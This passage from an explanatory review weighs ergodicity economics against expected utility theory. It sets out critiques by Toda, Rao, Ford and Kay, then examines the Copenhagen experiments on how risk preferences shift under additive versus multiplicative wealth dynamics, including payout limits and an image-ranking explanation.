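The example is a good objection to using growth rates over short horizons, but it does not favour expected utility theory in general. Someone with logarithmic utility ranks options by the same averages and also chooses A. Anyone with isoelastic utility and η above 1 chooses A too, because these functions fall without limit as wealth approaches zero. A person with square-root utility would choose B.

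A defender of growth-optimality can reply that three rounds are too few. After about 7,000 rounds, the disaster in B is more likely than not to have happened, and from then on A is probably ahead, though by then neither option leaves any money to spend. Doctor and colleagues anticipate this reply. For any finite number of rounds, they can choose a rarer and larger disaster that produces the same result, so no fixed horizon is long enough for every bet.

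### Spending the money

People also want to spend their wealth, and they care when they spend it. Doctor and colleagues mention that people try to avoid sharp temporary drops in income and that they spend more while raising children. A single growth rate can't capture these preferences.

Toda puts the problem in a form that economists routinely solve. An investor lives through youth, middle age and retirement, and starts with nothing. In each period t they receive income Y and choose how much to consume, C, and what share θ of the rest to invest in stocks. Wealth then follows

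x(t+1) = [R_f + (R − R_f)θ] · (x(t) − C + Y),

where R and R_f are the factors by which stocks and the safe asset multiply money over the period. Given a utility function for consumption and data on incomes and returns, an economist can compute the best plan. A person who cared only about growth would have a simpler plan, which is never to spend anything. If wealth grows at 4.5% a year and its owner spends 3% of it annually, only 1.5% is left. In retirement, the last period, there is no later growth to maximise.

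In an earlier version of their paper, Peters and Adamou present it as an advantage that wealth can evolve in any way, not only through income and consumption. A growth theorist could therefore build a spending plan into the dynamics. The theory would then take spending as given, whereas Toda's investor has to choose it.

Rao raises the related problem that economists use utility functions to explain many choices that involve no gamble, such as how much people work, and a function that depends only on wealth dynamics explains little about these choices. He also notes that people will pay to learn an outcome early even when they can do nothing with the information. Isoelastic utility can't represent this, because the single parameter η governs both dislike of risk and dislike of uneven consumption over time. Rao acknowledges that standard expected utility theory has this weakness too. Farmer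 points out that modern finance often uses a more general theory, originating with David Kreps and Evan Porteus, in which people do not maximise expected utility over their lifetime consumption.

### Are the two theories ever compatible?

Ford and Kay (2023), in *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, argue that growth-optimal approaches are always incompatible with expected utility theory. They see ergodicity economics as traditional growth optimisation with a new metaphysical justification, and conclude that no general theory of decisions under uncertainty can leave out psychology.

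Their claim only seems to contradict Peters and Adamou's theorem. The theorem is limited to options that meet its conditions, while expected utility theory requires a person to rank all lotteries. Suppose a coin toss decides whether someone's wealth will grow at 5% or at 1% a year forever, and the alternative is a certain 3%. The probability that the gamble ends up ahead approaches one half, so by Peters and Adamou's criterion neither option is better. They can't be equally good either, because the gamble would then, for the same reason, also be exactly as good as a certain 4%, which is clearly better than 3%.

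Someone with logarithmic utility has no such difficulty and is indifferent between the gamble and 3%, since the average of 5% and 1% is 3%. A growth theorist could also average the growth rates, but that would mean averaging over two histories when the person will live only one, which is what Peters objects to in expected utility theory. Peters and Adamou's ergodicity condition excludes gambles of this kind, so they are not counterexamples to the theorem, but the theory then provides no rule for deciding whether to take them.

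Eleven defenders of the programme replied in the same issue of *Econ Journal Watch* (Hulme, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues, 2023). They read Ford and Kay as saying that the growth theory works only where no measurable uncertainty remains, which would make it a trivial version of expected utility theory. They respond that uncertainty is large where their model operates. The example of the two investors above supports this, since the growth-optimal investor still has a 31% chance of being behind after 25 years. But that figure also counts against the theory, because its main argument for maximising growth is that the growth-optimal choice is almost certain to win.

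In *Rejoinder on Ergodicity Economics*, Ford and Kay say that the reply misinterprets their paper and does not answer their criticism. Hulme and colleagues say Ford and Kay claim the theories are equivalent, but Ford and Kay's paper calls them incompatible.

Hulme and colleagues also argue that the growth theory makes its own predictions, namely that a person will act as if they had linear utility when changes in wealth are additive and logarithmic utility when they are multiplicative. But someone with a single, fixed utility function can behave in much the same way. For example, a person with $100,000 and logarithmic utility will refuse to stake everything on Peters's coin, but will accept a toss that wins $50 or loses $40. They will value that toss at almost exactly the $5 that linear utility would give, because the logarithm is nearly straight over such a small range. An experiment meant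 to tell the theories apart must therefore account for the size of the stakes relative to the wealth the person has in mind.

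## Do people's choices change with wealth dynamics as the theory predicts?

Growth optimality predicts that a person's η will be 0 under additive dynamics and 1 under multiplicative dynamics. The rival prediction is that each person's η stays the same when the dynamics change. An experimenter can estimate each person's η under both dynamics and see which prediction is closer.

The experiments partly answer Toda, who calls ergodicity economics pseudoscience because it has produced few testable claims. He accepts that its formula for dividing money between shares and a safe asset could be tested against what investors do, but he sees no predictions for problems that involve income and spending. The experiments don't supply those predictions, but they do test the theory. Before their main experiment, Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues (2023) stated in *Are risk preferences optimal?* that unchanged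 risk preferences across the two conditions would count against their hypothesis.

### The first experiments

Meder, Rabe and colleagues (2021) ran the first test, reported in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*. They put 18 people in a brain scanner in Copenhagen on two days, one for each kind of dynamics. Participants started each day with 1,000 Danish kroner (about $155) and watched nine abstract images appear 37 times each. On the additive day, each image added or subtracted a fixed amount of up to 428 kroner. On the multiplicative day, each image multiplied their wealth by a fixed factor between about a half and a little over two.

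Participants then made 312 choices a day between two pairs of images, where each pair stood for a coin toss between two effects. They did not see the results. At the end of each day, the experimenters drew ten of the chosen tosses at random and applied them to each participant's wealth.

The most likely value of η was 0.15 on the additive day and 1.15 on the multiplicative day. The average increase was 1.00 (95% interval 0.83 to 1.17), and all 18 people were closer to the growth-optimal pair of values than to any single η. Linear and logarithmic utility favour different options in 25 of the 312 choices. In those 25, participants took the logarithmic option 72% of the time on the multiplicative day, as predicted, but they took it 49% of the time on the additive day, when under the theory they should mostly have avoided it. These percentages also show that people became more cautious under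 multiplicative dynamics, but only the fitted model shows a close match to linear utility.

Doctor and colleagues criticised an early version of this study. They mainly object that Meder and colleagues applied expected utility to each round separately, although participants received only a final payout. That payout depended on ten rounds out of 312 and had to lie between 0 and 4,000 kroner over the two days, so the dynamics were not purely additive or multiplicative. Doctor and colleagues also think that the consequences of a choice were harder to assess on the multiplicative day. People tend to avoid risks whose probabilities they don't know, so participants could have become more cautious that day without any change in their utility function.

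Doctor and colleagues add that even a flawless refutation of expected utility theory would not be new. Economists have known since the work of Maurice Allais that people violate the theory, and many now use prospect theory, a psychological model of gains and losses in which people also give probabilities too much or too little weight. Meder and colleagues compared their model with a version of prospect theory, but they left out probability weighting because every toss was fifty-fifty. Weighting can still affect choices between such tosses, because someone who gives the better outcome less than half the weight will avoid tosses whose two outcomes are far apart.

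Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues (2022), in *The influence of ergodicity on risk affinity of timed and non-timed respondents*, replaced the images with numbers. They analysed data from 81 economics students in Brussels who each made 80 choices, mostly between two bets with the same expected change but different spreads. In the additive half, the two bets also had the same growth rate, while in the multiplicative half the safer bet always had the higher growth rate. Some students saw a clock counting up next to each choice, but nothing happened if they were slow.

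Students who saw the clock picked the safer bet more often in the multiplicative half, but the clock made no difference to additive choices. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues conclude that intuitive decisions follow time averages. But their test compares hurried students with unhurried ones, not additive choices with multiplicative ones, and growth optimality does not imply that only people in a hurry should be cautious. The prizes also went to the six students with the highest final capital, which rewards large risks.

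### The 2026 experiment

Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues (2026) ran a larger version of Meder and colleagues' experiment, reported in *Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk*. Peters is a co-author, as is Hulme, who also worked on the first experiment. The team registered their design and analysis in advance, after a pilot with 11 people. They planned to test at least 50 people and stop once the data were ten times more likely under one hypothesis than under the other. They recruited 68 and excluded ten, eight of them for not learning the images well enough, which left 58.

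Each participant did an additive and a multiplicative session in random order, with nine new images in each. They started with 1,000 points and watched the images change their wealth 135 times, about 15 times per image. After every 45 showings, they picked the better of two images 15 times to check what they had learned. Then they made 160 choices between coin tosses, with 2.2 seconds for each.

The new design addresses several criticisms of the first. Participants could see their wealth throughout, whereas in the earlier experiment they had to guess it. They saw the result of every toss they chose, and every result changed their wealth and therefore their payout. Meder and colleagues had discarded learning sequences that took wealth below zero or above 5,000 kroner, which affected the two days differently. Skjold and colleagues drew the sequences at random without such limits.

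One choice from the multiplicative session shows how the experiment distinguishes linear from logarithmic utility. The first toss multiplies wealth by 0.427 or 2.164, and the second by 1.006 or 1.184. The expected gain is 30% for the first and 9.5% for the second, so a person with linear utility would choose the first. In the long run, the first shrinks wealth by 4% a round while the second grows it by 9%, so a person with logarithmic utility would choose the second. A person with isoelastic utility would switch from the first to the second as η rises past about 0.6.

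For the group, the most likely η was 0.10 in the additive session (95% interval −0.08 to 0.27) and 1.06 in the multiplicative one (0.66 to 1.46). Each interval contains the value predicted for that session, and the two do not overlap. The estimate was higher in the multiplicative session for all 58 people, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the statistical model pulls each person's estimate towards the group average for that session. A person whose choices were mostly noise would therefore tend to show the same shift as everyone else.

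People who were more cautious than average in one session also tended to be more cautious than average in the other, with a correlation of 0.44 between their two values. The strict form of growth optimality predicts the same two values for everyone, so it does not explain these consistent differences. Skjold and colleagues conclude that personality and dynamics both matter, but that dynamics matter more in this setting.

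### What a fixed utility function would predict

Skjold and colleagues describe their rival model as "a specific interpretation" of expected utility theory. It assumes a person applies one η to the wealth on the screen, one round at a time. The data clearly contradict that model. But participants received their money only at the end, so Doctor and colleagues' main objection applies to the new experiment too. Ford, Kay's co-author, likewise complains in a forum comment that work on ergodicity economics often treats expected utility as if it applied only to static problems.

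A person with a fixed utility function would choose differently depending on what the function covers. If it covers everything they own, they would choose almost as if they had linear utility in both sessions, because the average payout was 500 kroner (about $75) and most utility functions are nearly straight over such a small amount. They would take the first toss in the example above. Unless limits on the payout changed participants' choices, the multiplicative result counts against this version of the fixed-utility theory.

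Now suppose the person has logarithmic utility for the payout alone. In the multiplicative session, the logarithm of final wealth is the sum of the logarithms of all the factors, so later rounds do not affect how the person values the current toss. The person ranks tosses by the average logarithm of their factors, and the experiment correctly finds η = 1. With other isoelastic functions, the person's choices in each round also reflect their η, because the expectation value of a product of independent factors is the product of their expectation values.

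In the additive session, later rounds do matter. For example, a player may have to choose between a toss that loses 407 points or wins 440.5 and one that loses 144.5 or wins 108.5. A player with linear utility would take the first, which gains 17 points on average while the second loses 18. A player with logarithmic utility would take the second at a wealth of 1,000 points, but the first above about 2,350. Always taking the toss with the higher expected change would gain a player about 31 points a round, or 5,000 over the session if nothing limited their wealth. A player with logarithmic utility who expects to finish with several thousand points should therefore take the first toss even when the screen shows 1,000. Uncertainty about the later gains would make them somewhat more cautious, but an analyst who used only the wealth on the screen would still underestimate their η.

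A fixed logarithmic utility of the payout could thus produce a low η in the additive session and an η of 1 in the multiplicative one. It would also explain why the same people were cautious in both. However, it implies that η should rise during the additive session, as fewer rounds remain to add to the player's wealth, but Skjold and colleagues found the same difference between sessions whether they used the first or the second half of the choices. A fixed utility function also does not explain why the group should centre on 1 in the multiplicative session, rather than on 0.5 or 2.

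### Limits on the payout

A maximum payout can make even a person with linear utility look cautious under multiplicative dynamics. Meder and colleagues limited each day's payout to 2,000 kroner. Their preprint, *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (2019), lists the exact factors for each image. One possible choice was between a toss for 0.447 or 1.830 and a toss for 0.818 or 1.223. If a player starts with 1,000 kroner and the same toss counts ten times, the expected payouts are:

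| | First toss (0.447 or 1.830) | Second toss (0.818 or 1.223) |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 3,660 kroner | 1,225 kroner |
| Limit of 2,000 kroner | 760 kroner | 1,100 kroner |

A player who wants the highest expected payout takes the first toss if there is no limit but the second if there is one, because the very lucky sequences that made the first toss attractive can no longer pay more than 2,000 kroner. On the additive day, the limits of 0 and 2,000 kroner are equally far from the starting wealth, so they affect wins and losses about equally. The limit therefore increases the difference between the two days' estimates in the direction that growth optimality predicts.

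This could explain the results only if participants knew or suspected there was a limit. The payout instructions that Meder and colleagues quote do not mention one.

The 2026 experiment also had limits. The performance payment ranged from 0 to 5,000 kroner. Growth-optimal choices in the multiplicative session would typically multiply wealth almost 6,000-fold over 160 rounds, so Skjold and colleagues used control measures to keep in-game wealth within a reasonable range. They tried to make these controls hard to notice, but they list them, along with the short time frame and the absence of real losses, as reasons why people might depart from the exact predictions. In their first test, they therefore checked only whether η was higher in the multiplicative session.

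### Ranking the images

The experimenters' choice of images also allows a simpler explanation, in which participants ignore wealth dynamics. Suppose someone remembers only the order of the nine images, ranks them from 1 (worst) to 9 (best), and chooses the pair with the higher average rank. In the example with factors of 0.427 and 2.164, the images rank 1 and 9, for an average of 5. The images for 1.006 and 1.184 rank 5 and 6, for an average of 5.5. This person chooses the second toss, as someone with logarithmic utility would.

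The agreement arises because Meder and colleagues spaced their images evenly in kroner on the additive day and evenly in the logarithm of the factor on the multiplicative day. With this spacing, ordering the tosses by the average rank of each pair of images gives the same order as their growth rates.

Skjold and colleagues spaced their images less evenly, but the rule still works. After they removed choices in which one toss was plainly better, 126 remained in each session. Each offers a toss between the best and worst of four images or a toss between the middle two. The average ranks are tied in 34 of these choices. In the other 92, following the rule always gives the growth-optimal toss, in both sessions. In the multiplicative session, linear and logarithmic utility predict different choices in 19 of those 92. A participant who followed this rule, and guessed when the ranks were tied, would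 appear to switch from linear to logarithmic utility.

The learning checks cannot rule this out, because participants could pass them by knowing only which of two images was better. Skjold and colleagues did test another simple habit, repeating the kind of choice that had just paid off, and found that it did not explain the results. Ranking seems a natural way to compare four images in 2.2 seconds, but it does not fit all the results. On the additive day of the first experiment, ranking would have led people to choose the linear option in the 25 choices that distinguish between the two functions, but they chose it only about half the time.

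Images with unevenly spaced wealth changes would distinguish between the two explanations. Suppose five images in an additive session change wealth by −20, −10, 0, 10 and 400 points. A growth-optimal participant would prefer a toss between −20 and 400, which gains 190 points on average, to a toss between 0 and 10, which gains 5 on average. Someone who compared average ranks would choose the second toss.
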